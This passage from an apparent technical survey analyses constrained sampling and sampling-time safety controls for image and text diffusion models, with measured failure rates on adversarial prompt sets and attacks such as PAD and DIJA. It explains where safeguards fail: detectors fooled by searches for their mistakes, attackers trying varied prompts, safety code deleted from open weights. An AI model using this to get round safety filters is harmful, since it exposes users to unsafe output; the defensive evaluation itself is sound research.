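C is defined for finished samples, and a noisy version of an acceptable sample usually lies outside C. Suppose the constraint fixes one pixel at 0.5. At ᾱ = 0.01, the noisy value of that pixel should have a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.995, but projection always sets it to 0.5. If the constraint fixes a whole region, the network receives a noise-free patch inside a noisy image, a kind of input that did not occur in training.

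Inequality constraints cause a different error. Let the data be 0 or 4 with equal probability, and let C contain every number from 0 upwards. Both values satisfy the constraint, so each should make up half of the output. But once the noise is low enough to separate the two values, it pushes half of the noisy versions of 0 below zero and almost none of those of 4. With many small steps at each noise level, PDM samples from the part of the noisy density that lies inside C, and only a third of that part comes from 0. As the noise falls further, paths can no longer cross from one value to the other, so 0 makes up about a third of the finished samples instead of half, even though every sample satisfies the constraint.

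The PDM paper acknowledges that projecting noisy samples pulls them away from the learned distribution. Christopher, Seamann and colleagues (2025) add in *Constrained Diffusion for Protein Design with Hard Structural Constraints* that projected states gather near the boundary of C, and that the solver can get trapped on complex non-convex sets.

PDM also did badly in a comparison in *Predict-Project-Renoise* (Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe, 2026), which used nonlinear equality constraints. These leave only a thin curved set of acceptable points. The constraint was met within a small tolerance by 1.4% of PDM's samples for points in the plane and 0.8% for simulated waves. An exact final projection would have given 100%, so the solver must have failed to reach C within the compute allowed. Obstacle avoidance is easier in this respect because most of the space around an obstacle is acceptable.

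### Correcting the predicted sample instead

The protein method of Christopher and colleagues applies the constraint to the clean-sample estimate x̂₀, where it has a meaning, and then returns to the noisy state. Each step predicts x̂₀, corrects it, and adds fresh noise at the next, lower level. The correction minimises

‖x − x̂₀‖² + w · (distance from x to C)²

The solution lies on the line from x̂₀ to the nearest point of C, and the correction divides the distance to C by 1 + w. A weight of 99 therefore removes 99% of the violation. The method keeps w small while the estimate is blurred and raises it as the noise falls. An exact projection at the last step is then enough to guarantee that the sample satisfies the constraints. In protein design, C includes bond lengths and angles between neighbouring atoms as well as bonds between distant parts of the chain. The solver alternates between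 these local and global requirements. Christopher and colleagues report that the proteins generated in their design tasks satisfied the bonding and geometric constraints perfectly, without a loss of structural diversity.

A corrected estimate can still be unrealistic, because the nearest acceptable point to a blurred average may not resemble any real sample. Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe therefore adjust the noisy state until the network's prediction from it satisfies the constraint. This prediction tends to stay realistic because the network has learned to output plausible data. The sampler then adds noise to the prediction and repeats the procedure several times at the same noise level.

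The method approximates an ideal version that draws a random acceptable sample from the candidates behind the noisy state and adds noise to it. Repeating this at a fixed noise level provably leads to the correct distribution of noisy states from any starting point. In the two-point example, one repetition is enough because the only acceptable candidate is +1. The practical method replaces the random draw with a single prediction, which introduces a bias that repetition does not remove. This bias is small only when the candidates cluster around one acceptable sample. They rarely do at high noise, so the blurred early estimate can still distort the frequencies.

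The table gives the share of samples that met the constraint within tolerance. In the wave test, trajectories of a chaotic equation had to match a nonlinear measurement at three points in time.

| Method | Points in the plane | Waves | Artificial jumps in the waves (ideal: 1) | Time for the waves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict-Project-Renoise | 79.0% | 82.7% | 1.8 | 80 s |
| CPS, which projects the clean-sample estimate | 31.6% | 0% | 4.5 | 51 s |
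| PDM | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.5 | 296 s |
| DPS | 1.0% | 0% | 17.1 | 26 s |

Even the best method, Predict-Project-Renoise, fails about one time in five. It stops each projection after at most eight solver iterations, and more iterations or repetitions would make it fail less often but take more computation. In two dimensions, its samples were no closer to the correct distribution than those of CPS. On a nearest-neighbour test where a perfect match scores 0.5, Predict-Project-Renoise scored 0.375, CPS 0.373 and PDM 0.002.

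### Barrier functions

A barrier function b is a differentiable safety margin that is zero or positive exactly on C. For a round obstacle with centre c and radius r, it can be

b(x) = ‖x − c‖² − r²

Let f be the velocity of the base model, with time running from noise to data, and let u be a correction. A barrier method chooses the smallest correction that keeps the margin from falling too fast:

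minimise ‖u‖² subject to ∇b · (f + u) ≥ −αb

The left side of the condition is the rate at which the margin changes. The margin may shrink, but only in proportion to what remains of it, so it never falls below zero. With a single constraint the solution is a formula. If f already meets the condition, u is zero. Otherwise

u = −(∇b · f + αb) / ‖∇b‖² × ∇b

The window theorem for Safety-Guided Flow assumes that Safety-Guided Flow's push increases such a margin, whereas a barrier method computes a correction that increases it. The barrier method needs neither a trained estimate of h nor a prediction of the finished sample.

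An ordinary barrier keeps a safe state safe, but generation starts from noise, which almost always lies outside C. Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*, solve this by adding an allowance q to the margin. The allowance starts at least as large as the initial violation and shrinks to zero by the end. The states with b + q ≥ 0 form a tube that contains the starting noise and narrows until it equals C. For steps of length Δ, the correction must ensure that

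(b + q) after the step ≥ (1 − αΔ) × (b + q) before the step

If b + q starts nonnegative and αΔ is at most 1, b + q stays nonnegative at every step. At the end q is zero, so b ≥ 0 and the sample lies in C, which need not be convex. The sampler draws the noise for each step before computing the correction, so the correction can cancel any draw, however large, and the limit on bounded pushes does not apply.

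Gadginmath and colleagues also argue that the tube disturbs the base model little, because most of the correction happens early, when the noise is high. They support this with a bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between guided and unguided samples, but the bound is wrong. Suppose the last step produces a Gaussian number and the correction raises every negative value to 0. The output is then 0 with positive probability, whereas under the base model that probability is zero, so the divergence is infinite even though the claimed bound is finite. The proof fixes the noise to determine the correction but then treats the next state as if the noise were still random. The evidence that the samples stay close to the base model is therefore experimental.

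In one experiment, generated bedroom pictures had to contain a given window of 50 by 70 pixels. All finished samples satisfied the constraint. A measure of variety outside the window fell from 7.35 to about 6.6. The correction added about 13% to the running time. In another experiment, the bottom third of the picture had to be dark. The tube produced a room with dark furniture, whereas projection at every step produced a black strip unrelated to the rest of the scene.

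The earlier the correction was switched off, the worse the result. With time running from 1 at pure noise to 0, stopping at 0.05 left the window intact, stopping at 0.3 removed its fine lines, stopping at 0.6 violated the constraint substantially, and stopping at 0.9 left no window. The test used one image and one random seed, but the result agrees with the proof, which requires the condition at every step. Correcting only a few early steps may be enough to steer the general content of an image, but not to enforce a hard constraint on detail.

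### Two other ways into the safe set

*Safe Flow Matching* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the original margin and lets α grow without limit as sampling nears its end whenever b is negative. If α equals 1/(time left), for example, the violation shrinks at least in proportion to the time left and reaches zero at the end. The correction can become abrupt if a large violation remains late in sampling.

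*SafeFlowMatcher* (Yang, Jang and Han, 2026) separates generation from correction. It first generates a candidate path without safety control, usually in one step. It then refines the path with a weakened version of the base velocity while a barrier moves each waypoint into the safe set. A one-step candidate is the clean-sample estimate, but safety does not depend on its quality because the barrier can start from any candidate path.

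The barrier requires the margin to rise at a rate of at least k(δ − b)^ρ while it is below a target δ, where ρ is between 0 and 1. Integrating this gives the longest time that a waypoint can take to reach the target:

(δ − b)^(1−ρ) / (k(1−ρ))

With ρ = 0.5 and an initial shortfall of 0.25, this is 1/k. The correction phase lasts one unit of time, so k must be greater than 1, and greater still if the planner relaxes the barrier at first.

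Yang and colleagues designed the two phases to avoid local traps. If a barrier acts while the path is still forming, some waypoints can get stuck at the edge of an obstacle while neighbouring waypoints keep moving. The path is then useless because it has a gap, even though every waypoint is safe. In Yang and colleagues' maze tests, between 69% and 100% of paths from SafeDiffuser, an earlier method that applies barriers throughout diffusion sampling, contained such a trap. SafeFlowMatcher produced none in 100 runs.

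The table compares each barrier method with the same sampler without the barrier.

| Test | Safety without barrier | Safety with barrier | Quality without and with barrier | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues, robot moving in a plane, 1,000 runs | 11.0% | 100% | end-point error 0.027 and 0.029 | 1.5 |
| Dai and colleagues, robot arm, 1,000 runs | 14.0% | 100% | end-point error 0.023 and 0.061 | 2.9 |
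| Yang and colleagues, maze, 100 runs | obstacles violated | no violation | score 1.632 and 1.632 | 1.3 per step |
| Gadginmath and colleagues, pushing a block smoothly, 100 episodes | 14 violations per episode | none | reward 0.92 and 0.92 | 1.3 |

Enforcing safety nearly tripled the robot arm's end-point error, which is the difference between the generated and recorded goal positions. It also made the paths in the plane less smooth, because the unguided paths were almost straight and ran through the obstacles.

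The three methods can't be ranked because their tasks differ too much. Results varied widely even for the same baseline, SafeDiffuser, whose three versions were safe in only 5% to 16% of runs in the plane, while two of the three kept the required margin in the maze. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

### What the barrier proofs assume

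The proofs require a known, differentiable function b whose gradient is nonzero wherever a correction is needed. At the centre of a round obstacle, for instance, the gradient is zero and the formula gives no direction. There must also be a correction that meets every condition at once. With several obstacles, the conditions for one waypoint can contradict each other, which is one reason SafeFlowMatcher relaxes them at the start.

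Step size matters because the solver replaces b with a linear approximation. For the round obstacle, the true margin after a step d equals the approximation plus ‖d‖², so the approximation never overstates the margin. For a constraint such as "match this patch", where b is a tolerance minus a squared distance, the approximation overstates the margin by ‖d‖². Gadginmath and colleagues measured maximum single-step errors of 5.8 to 22.7, depending on how the tube narrowed, compared with a final tolerance of 0.005. They found no violations in the finished samples, but they do not prove a bound on the accumulated error. Their theorem assumes that the sampler meets the exact condition at every step, but the sampler they ran meets only the approximate one.

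The approximation also seems to fail in models that generate a compressed representation and decode it into an image. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the required window came out blurred and discoloured. Gadginmath and colleagues attribute this to the decoder, because different representations can decode to similar images. But a barrier evaluated on the decoded image tests the same image the user receives, so that alone cannot explain the failure. More likely, the steps never met the condition, either because the decoder is too curved for a straight-line approximation or because it cannot produce that exact patch.

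### Rejection and its cost

Rejection sampling requires only a program that checks whether a sample lies in C, which can be a chemistry simulator or any other code without a usable gradient. Every accepted sample lies in C, and the accepted samples exactly follow the base model's distribution restricted to C. Neither projection nor a barrier function reproduces that distribution exactly in general.

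Each success takes 1/p samples on average, where p is the share that pass, because the first sample is always necessary and sampling starts again with probability 1 − p. The average N therefore satisfies

N = 1 + (1 − p)N, which gives N = 1/p

If p = 1.7%, the first success takes about 59 samples on average, and it takes 175 samples to have a 95% chance of at least one success.

If guidance raises the pass rate from p to s and multiplies the compute per sample by c, each satisfying sample takes as much compute on average as c/s unguided samples, instead of 1/p. Jaiswal and Farooque measured both s and c on CIFAR-10, where guidance made each step about 6% slower.

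| Constraint | Pass rate without guidance | Pass rate with guidance | Reduction in sampling time per satisfying sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough red pixels | 30.8% | 97.2% | 3.0 times |
| Top half brighter | 22.5% | 99.5% | 4.2 times |
| Strict red-pixel test | 1.7% | 95.5–99.0% | 53–55 times |

The last figure is uncertain because the 1.7% rate comes from only 2,000 unguided samples. The rate's confidence interval allows a reduction of between 38 and 77 times. The comparison also leaves out the work of labelling data and training the estimator. Rejection alone may well take less work when only a few samples are needed and unguided samples often satisfy the constraint.

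### Guiding first and checking afterwards

Guidance and rejection work well together because guidance makes success likely and a final check removes the failures. On the strict red-pixel test, where 95.5% of guided samples pass, an accepted sample takes as much compute as 1.11 unguided samples, compared with 59 for rejection alone. The guarantee comes entirely from the check, so it holds however inaccurate the guidance is.

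Guidance does not have to be very reliable to make rejection sampling faster. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, guidance for greyscale images fails 40% of the time and makes sampling 27% slower. If a check rejects the failures, each accepted image takes on average 2.1 times as long as a single unguided sample, compared with 13.9 times without guidance.

The system also needs a rule for repeated failure. At a 95.5% pass rate, three attempts in a row fail about once in 11,000 requests. The guarantee holds only if the system then returns nothing instead of its best failed attempt. A robot that cannot wait for another attempt needs a safe fallback, such as stopping. Projection and barrier methods had perfect test results, and adding the same final check would guarantee every sample they release.

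The check does not correct how often each kind of acceptable sample appears. Accepted samples follow the guided distribution restricted to C, so any kind that guidance makes too rare stays too rare. Image quality scores may not reveal this. For the brightness constraint, Jaiswal and Farooque measured a Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) of 39.2 with guidance and 42.4 with rejection, although only rejection exactly reproduces the base model's distribution of acceptable images.

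### Explicit and semantic constraints

"Stay outside this obstacle" is an explicit constraint. Given the obstacle's position and size, a planner can use a short formula to check whether a point satisfies the constraint and to compute the distance and gradient that projection and barrier methods need. Users can still write the wrong formula. A planner that checks only waypoints can produce a path that cuts through a thin obstacle between two of them. The smoothness constraint for the block-pushing robot limits the average of the squared changes in motion, so a path with one violent jerk can still satisfy it if the rest of the motion is smooth enough.

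"Is not harmful" is a semantic constraint, and nobody has a formula that decides it from pixels. Developers have to substitute a classifier, and the proofs then apply to the set of images that the classifier accepts. Gadginmath and colleagues tried using classifiers and the image-text model CLIP as barrier functions, but the attempts failed several times. The classifier sometimes rated unsafe samples as safe with high confidence, so the barrier condition held and the filter made no correction.

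Rejection with a classifier has the same limit. Suppose 20% of a model's outputs are harmful, and the classifier misses 5% of these while accepting every harmless output. Then 1% of all outputs are harmful and accepted, and 80% are harmless and accepted, so about 1.2% of accepted outputs are harmful. Drawing more samples does not lower this share. Exact guidance towards outputs the classifier accepts would not lower it either, because it produces the same distribution as rejection.

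Methods that optimise against the classifier could do worse than 1.2%, because their search can find classifier mistakes that the base model's own outputs would almost never trigger. Rejection is exposed only to the mistakes that those outputs trigger. A barrier method searches for the smallest change that makes the classifier accept an image, and projection searches for the nearest accepted image. Attackers use the same search to build adversarial examples, which are images altered just enough to fool a classifier while their content stays the same.

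## Safety controls that act during sampling

For semantic constraints such as "is not harmful", sampling-time safety controls use a list of words, a collection of unsafe examples or a detector to estimate how the denoising should change. They often make this estimate while the sample is still mostly noise.

### Steering with prompts

In text-to-image models, classifier-free guidance usually exaggerates the difference between the network's predictions for the user's prompt and for an empty prompt. Negative prompting reverses the sign for a second prompt that describes unwanted content. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), which Patrick Schramowski and colleagues introduced in 2022, extends this idea with a fixed list of unsafe concepts. At each step, it replaces the clean-sample estimate with

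x̂₀ + λ(x̂₀(prompt) − x̂₀) − μ(x̂₀(unsafe) − x̂₀)

Here x̂₀ on its own is the estimate for an empty prompt, λ sets the strength of guidance towards the user's prompt, and μ sets the strength of guidance away from the unsafe concepts.

Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, derive the correct strength for such a push. Let p be the probability that the current noisy state will end in unwanted content, so that h = 1 − p. Then

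∇log h = −p/(1−p) × (∇log pₜ(x | unwanted) − ∇log pₜ(x))

The weight p/(1−p) is the odds of an unwanted result, where p is its probability. The weight is 0.01 when p is 1%, 1 when p is 50% and 99 when p is 99%. Ordinary negative prompting keeps the weight constant, so it alters samples that were never at risk and steers too weakly when a sample is almost certain to contain the unwanted content. In the first steps, p is close to the overall share of unwanted outputs.

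SLD varies its weight and acts only on the pixels where the predictions for the user's prompt and the unsafe concepts overlap. Koulischer and colleagues call this a heuristic and note that it does not explicitly account for the noise level. Their method starts from an assumed value of p and updates it after every step. p rises if the new state lies closer to the prediction of a model of the unwanted content than to the base model's prediction.

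They tested this by removing one class at a time from CIFAR-10. For all four classes they removed, when few forbidden images remained, their method preserved image quality and the balance of the other classes better than negative prompting and SLD did. Their test on Stable Diffusion 2 used only five prompts, and they did not use a detector to check whether the unwanted object had disappeared.

SAFREE, which Jaehong Yoon and colleagues introduced in 2024, edits the prompt's embedding. It finds words whose embeddings are close to those of unsafe concepts and projects these words' embeddings away from the unsafe concepts. The filter depends on the prompt and not on the noisy image, so a blurred early estimate cannot make it fail.

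SAFREE depends on the text encoder. Choi and Yoon found that nudity-related prompts cluster tightly in the embeddings of CLIP, the encoder in older models, but spread out in those of T5, which FLUX uses. With 8-step FLUX, SAFREE barely changed the failure rate on Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts, which stayed at about 65%.

### Safe Denoiser and the average unsafe image

Unsafe images can show a control what to avoid when the prompt contains no unsafe words. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models*, two of whom later developed Safety-Guided Flow, base their method on a simple decomposition. The average of all the candidates behind a noisy state is a mixture of the safe and unsafe averages:

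x̂₀ = (1−p) × safe average + p × unsafe average

Solving for the safe average gives

safe average = x̂₀ + p/(1−p) × (x̂₀ − unsafe average)

The weight is again the odds of an unsafe result. If every term is correct, replacing x̂₀ with the safe average at each step is the same as exact guidance. Kim and colleagues point out that SLD's weight grows with the distance between its two predictions, although a larger distance suggests a safer sample.

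In practice, Safe Denoiser has to estimate both the unsafe average and the odds. For the average, it takes N stored unsafe images x⁽ⁱ⁾ and weights each by how likely it is to have produced the current noisy state:

wᵢ ∝ exp(−‖xₜ − √ᾱ x⁽ⁱ⁾‖² / (2(1−ᾱ)))

It approximates the odds by the mean of the corresponding Gaussian densities, multiplied by a user-tuned constant. This leaves out the density of safe images, which would require a pass through the whole training set at every step. The weight therefore measures how close the state is to known unsafe images, but not whether safe images are closer.

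For nudity, the stored set was the 515 images that Safety-Guided Flow also uses, which is very few for estimating an average at high noise. Stable Diffusion 1.4 represents an image by 16,384 numbers. If these have a variance of about 1, a rough calculation shows that the best-matching stored image already gets about ten times the weight of the next one at the first step. The true unsafe average at that noise level is a blur of very many images, but the estimate is close to a single picture. The push then points away from that picture's pose and background as well as its nudity. An implementation that rescales the distances would spread the weight more evenly.

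Kim and colleagues apply the correction only in the early steps, because at low noise the stored images disturb fine detail. They also switch it off when the weight falls below a threshold. An intermediate threshold gave better results than always correcting or never correcting.

The decomposition does not guarantee safe text-to-image generation, even with perfect estimates, because the safe average replaces only the empty-prompt estimate. The sampler still adds the usual guidance towards the user's prompt, even if that prompt leads to unsafe content.

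The control's effect differed greatly between two tests without text prompts. When an ImageNet model was set to generate Chihuahuas, a classifier recognised the breed in 68% of images without the control and in none with it. In the other test, which aimed to avoid female faces, the control reduced their share only from 64.0% to 55.6%.

### Scoring the predicted image

A detector can take the place of stored examples. Na, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, apply a safety score g to the clean-sample estimate. Their method, STG, then changes the prompt's embedding c to raise the score:

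c ← c + ρ ∇_c g(x̂₀(xₜ, c))

The parameter ρ sets the step size. The method has the same estimation error in early denoising steps as plug-in guidance, but it updates the prompt embedding, so the model still generates an image that fits some text embedding.

In a two-dimensional test, Na and colleagues distorted the safety score without changing how it ranked the samples. STG stayed closer to the correct distribution than plug-in guidance on the noisy state did. Na and colleagues also prove that, for small ρ, STG is equivalent to guidance towards a certain safety probability. But the theorem does not show that this probability matches the true one, because STG itself defines it.

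On 95 nudity prompts from Ring-A-Bell, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced nudity 92% of the time without a control, 64% with SAFREE, 24% with SLD and 8% to 21% with STG, depending on its settings. NudeNet both guided STG and evaluated the images in these tests. In the violence tests, CLIP guided STG and a separate model, GPT-4o, evaluated the images. STG cut FLUX's failure rate on violence from 89% to between 30% and 72%. The settings that prevented more failures also changed the images more.

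STG requires more computation than the other controls because it differentiates through the image model. For a batch of four images, it raised memory use from 8 to 45 gigabytes and took 1.5 to 3.2 times as long. Half-precision arithmetic halved the memory use.

Choi and Yoon's velocity editing also scores the clean-sample estimate, and they acknowledge that this approximation becomes less accurate as the scorer's curvature increases. On the MMA-Diffusion nudity prompts, their method cut the failure rate from 66.5% to 5.2% with 8-step FLUX and from 41.7% to 7.5% with the 4-step model. They used one detector to guide the sampler and a different one to judge the results.

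Each scorer covers only its own concept, so a nudity scorer does not prevent violent images. A scorer trained for violence reduced the failure rate only from 82.4% to 42.8% on FLUX and from 80.8% to 49.6% on the 4-step model.

To save time and avoid altering harmless images, the method edits the velocity only if the prompt is similar enough to a list of unsafe words. With this filter, the method adds about 1% to the average time per image on ordinary prompts, but it does nothing about harmful prompts that the filter misses. On Ring-A-Bell, raising the similarity threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 increased FLUX's failure rate from 26.6% to 54.4%.

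### Setting the correction from the current state

*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) adds a controller to SLD or SAFREE. The controller compares noise predictions that the safeguard already computes, so it needs no detector or stored images. With SLD, for example, the direction to preserve comes from the difference between the predictions for the user's prompt and the empty prompt, and the direction to suppress comes from the difference between the predictions for the user's prompt and the unsafe concepts.

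At each step, the controller measures how much a proposed correction overlaps with the direction to preserve. It then applies the correction in full, applies it after removing part of the overlap, or leaves the original safeguard's step unchanged. The added correction starts to fade after 72% of the steps, so it acts for much longer than Safe Denoiser. The correction's strength depends on the angles between predictions and on fixed thresholds, not on an estimate of p.

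The table gives the percentage of images generated with Stable Diffusion 1.4 that NudeNet classified as unsafe. The last column is the Fréchet Inception Distance on ordinary prompts, where lower is better.

| Safeguard | Ring-A-Bell (79 prompts) | UnlearnDiff (116) | MMA-Diffusion (1,000) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7 | 80.9 | 96.2 | 25.0 |
| SLD | 48.1 | 62.9 | 88.1 | 36.5 |
| SLD and Safe Denoiser | 35.4 | 52.6 | 48.1 | 36.6 |
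| SLD and Decoupled Safety Control | 8.9 | 6.0 | 16.9 | 32.7 |
| SAFREE | 27.8 | 35.3 | 60.1 | 25.3 |
| SAFREE and Safe Denoiser | 12.7 | 20.7 | 46.9 | 22.6 |
| SAFREE and Decoupled Safety Control | 2.5 | 13.7 | 16.7 | 21.0 |

The reductions are large, and the controller added only 0.16 seconds to SAFREE's 4.9 seconds per image. Kim and colleagues suggest that Safe Denoiser lowers the distance by restoring some of the variety that strong prompt guidance removes. The lower distance does not mean that individual images improved. With both safeguards, the controller's images matched ordinary prompts slightly less well than the unprotected model's did.

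### Safety-Aware Denoiser for text

Text diffusion models use masks instead of Gaussian noise. Generation starts with every token (a word or part of a word) hidden, and the model fills in the text over many steps. Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026), in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, adapt Safe Denoiser to this setting. The unsafe average becomes a table of how often each token appears at each position in a set of unsafe texts, with more weight on texts that agree with the tokens revealed so far. The control then changes the model's token probabilities to

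p_model^(1+w) / p_unsafe^w, rescaled to sum to one

The weight w is η, a constant the user sets, multiplied by a score for how well the stored texts match the current one. At the first step, no token is visible, so every stored text matches equally well and w takes its maximum value, η. The control is therefore strongest when there is no information about what the text will say. If a quarter of the tokens are then visible and none match, w falls to about 4% of η.

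In the exact decomposition, the first weight would be the odds of an unsafe result, which are 0.25 for a prompt with a 20% risk. Yusuf and colleagues set η to 10 for LLaDA, a text diffusion model that produced unsafe text for 19.8% of the test prompts. The two values are only roughly comparable because their update works on logarithms of probabilities, but the gap suggests that the early push is much too strong for most prompts.

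The control acts during roughly the first quarter of the denoising steps. It reduced the rate of unsafe text from 19.8% to 14.8% for LLaDA and from 38.4% to 32.6% for MDLM, a smaller model. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, judged the outputs. MDLM's answers to harmless prompts stayed about as similar to reference texts as before.

Results against adversarial prompts were mixed. With the best settings for each defence, the control cut the success rate of the PAD attack on an instruction-tuned LLaDA from 45.6% to 29.6%, but it cut that of the DIJA attack only from 59.5% to 57.4%.

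The control also reduced the model's own refusal rate on direct harmful requests from 87.4% to 6.6%. The share of answers that a classifier judged harmful was low both without the control (4.6%) and with it (4.2%), so most of the new answers may be harmless or useless. However, Yusuf and colleagues warn that their automatic judges may be sensitive to the style of the output. They call their method a complementary safeguard and "not a safety certificate".

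### Why the controls fail

The best evidence that early estimation error causes failures comes from using STG with few denoising steps. On 8-step FLUX, the failure rate for nudity was 65.8% with STG and 64.6% without it. Choi and Yoon explain that STG changes nothing when NudeNet detects no nudity in the clean-sample estimate. NudeNet also detected nudity in most of the finished images, so it appears to have missed content in the estimates that it detected later.

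This does not prove that blur caused the misses. Choi and Yoon do not report how often the misses occurred, and a different detection threshold could explain some of them. The number of steps is probably not the only cause, since STG cut failures on violent prompts from 82.4% to 48.8% with the same sampler.

Weak detectors distort both the guidance and the reported results. For *Decoupled Safety Control*, five doctoral students judged 1,000 MMA-Diffusion images per method without knowing which method had produced them. The table compares the percentage they judged unsafe with the results of three automatic judges.

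| Judge | SLD and Safety-Guided Flow | SLD and Decoupled Safety Control | SAFREE and Safety-Guided Flow | SAFREE and Decoupled Safety Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 29.7 | 16.9 | 42.3 | 16.7 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 43.1 | 12.8 | 51.4 | 7.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 40.2 | 12.1 | 48.7 | 6.9 |
| People | 44.1 | 15.3 | 47.9 | 13.1 |

With SLD and Safety-Guided Flow, people flagged nearly 50% more unsafe images than NudeNet did. This supports the suspicion that Safety-Guided Flow partly steers away from what NudeNet recognises. For the new controller, NudeNet flagged slightly more unsafe images than people did. All four judges preferred the new controller, but its failure rate with SAFREE ranges from 6.9% to 16.7% depending on the judge.

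Safety controls can also fail because their set of unsafe examples is incomplete. Yusuf and colleagues changed only the collection of unsafe texts and found that LLaDA's rate of unsafe output fell by 5.0 percentage points with the best collection and 2.2 with the worst. The best collection came from the same source as the test prompts, an advantage an operator would not have with unfamiliar requests. For images, Kim and colleagues used 3,000 examples to cover seven categories of harm. Adding Safe Denoiser to SAFREE lowered the average probability of inappropriate content from 15.3% to 14.4%, but for illegal activity the probability rose from 14.4% to 16.1%.

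Harmful and harmless content can also be hard to separate. Choi and Yoon tested Differential Vector Erasure, which steers nudity prompts towards the concept "dressed". Its stronger setting cut the failure rate from 41.8% to 29.1%, but it removed most of the request along with the nudity. Under a model of human preferences, the images scored barely higher than unrelated images for matching their prompts. Velocity editing achieved a slightly lower failure rate with almost no drop in this score, so a better control can avoid some of the damage.

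*Decoupled Safety Control* attributes many failures of earlier safeguards to this entanglement. Its ablation supports the design as a whole, since replacing any one of the five stages with SAFREE's default raised the failure rate on MMA-Diffusion from 16.7% to between 39.4% and 49.2%. But the ablation does not measure how entangled each prompt is, so it cannot show how many failures entanglement causes.

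None of these studies separates the four causes. An experiment could do so by keeping the prompts, control and guidance strength fixed and replacing the early clean-sample estimate with fully denoised samples from the same noisy state. Any drop in failures would measure the effect of the early estimate. Human judges could count the detector's mistakes, and repeating the test with larger sets of unsafe examples would show how much coverage matters.

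### What the failure rates mean in use

A control that never fails in testing may still fail in use. If its true failure rate is q, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1−q)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, so the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. With no failures on the 79 Ring-A-Bell prompts, the limit would be 3.7%. Showing with the same confidence that a control fails less than once in a million attempts would take about three million tests without a failure.

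The best result in the table above, 2.5%, comes from two failures in 79 images, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 9%. Detector errors add to this uncertainty. If the detector misses a third of unsafe images, finding no failures in 1,000 tests is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.45%, instead of 0.3%.

Failure can become likely over repeated attempts even when the failure rate per attempt is low. At a 1% failure rate, the chance of at least one failure in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. At 16.7%, the chance of at least one failure in ten attempts is 84%.

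Repeated attempts with the same prompt are not fully independent. A rate of 16.7% could mean that the control fails one time in six on every prompt, or that it always fails on one prompt in six and never on the rest. In the second case, repeating a prompt that the control blocks will never get past it, but trying different prompts will soon find one that does. The published rates are averages over prompts, so they do not distinguish these cases.

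The image prompts also came from collections that predate the newer controls, so the measured rates apply only to attackers who do not adapt to the control. A determined attacker could succeed more often.

For a service with mostly ordinary users, the total number of harmful outputs matters more. Suppose it receives a million requests a day, and 1,000 of them resemble the MMA-Diffusion prompts. Without a control, about 960 of those would produce unsafe images. SAFREE with the new controller would reduce this to about 170 by NudeNet's count. That is a substantial benefit, but the operator still couldn't promise that the service never produces such images.

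### One layer among several

Sampling-time controls require no retraining, and an operator can add one to an existing model and update its examples or detector as the rules change. Some add almost nothing to the running time. Safe Denoiser, for example, took 3.20 seconds per image instead of 3.18. Sampling-time controls can also outperform methods that edit the model's weights. On MMA-Diffusion, the failure rate was 65.1% with RECE, which edits weights, and 16.7% with SAFREE combined with Decoupled Safety Control.

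Combining safety controls helps, but less than it would if they failed independently. On MMA-Diffusion, 96.2% of images were unsafe with neither control, 60.1% with SAFREE alone, 63.3% with Safe Denoiser alone, and 46.9% with both. Independent failures would have left about 40% unsafe, so the two controls tend to fail on the same prompts.

A check on the finished image should use a different detector from the one that guides the sampler. If a control leaves 13% of images unsafe and an independent check misses 5% of those, about 0.7% of attempts produce an unsafe image that reaches the user. But if the same detector is used for both, the remaining unsafe images are likely to be the ones it misses, so the check will probably miss more than 5% of them.

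For text, Yusuf and colleagues show that layering defenses is useful because different defenses work against different attacks. On the instruction-tuned LLaDA, a filter that rejects unnatural-looking prompts cut the DIJA attack's success rate from 59.5% to 12.2%, but the PAD attack's only from 45.6% to 41.3%. A safety reminder in the prompt cut PAD's success rate to 15.6% but did not reduce DIJA's. Adding the Safety-Aware Denoiser to the reminder lowered PAD's rate further, to 11.8%.

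Whoever runs the sampler decides whether to use any of these controls. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can delete the safety code, along with any output check, so for these models a sampling-time control mainly protects users who leave it on. Safety training changes the weights, so it stays in place when someone replaces the sampler, although further fine-tuning can weaken it.
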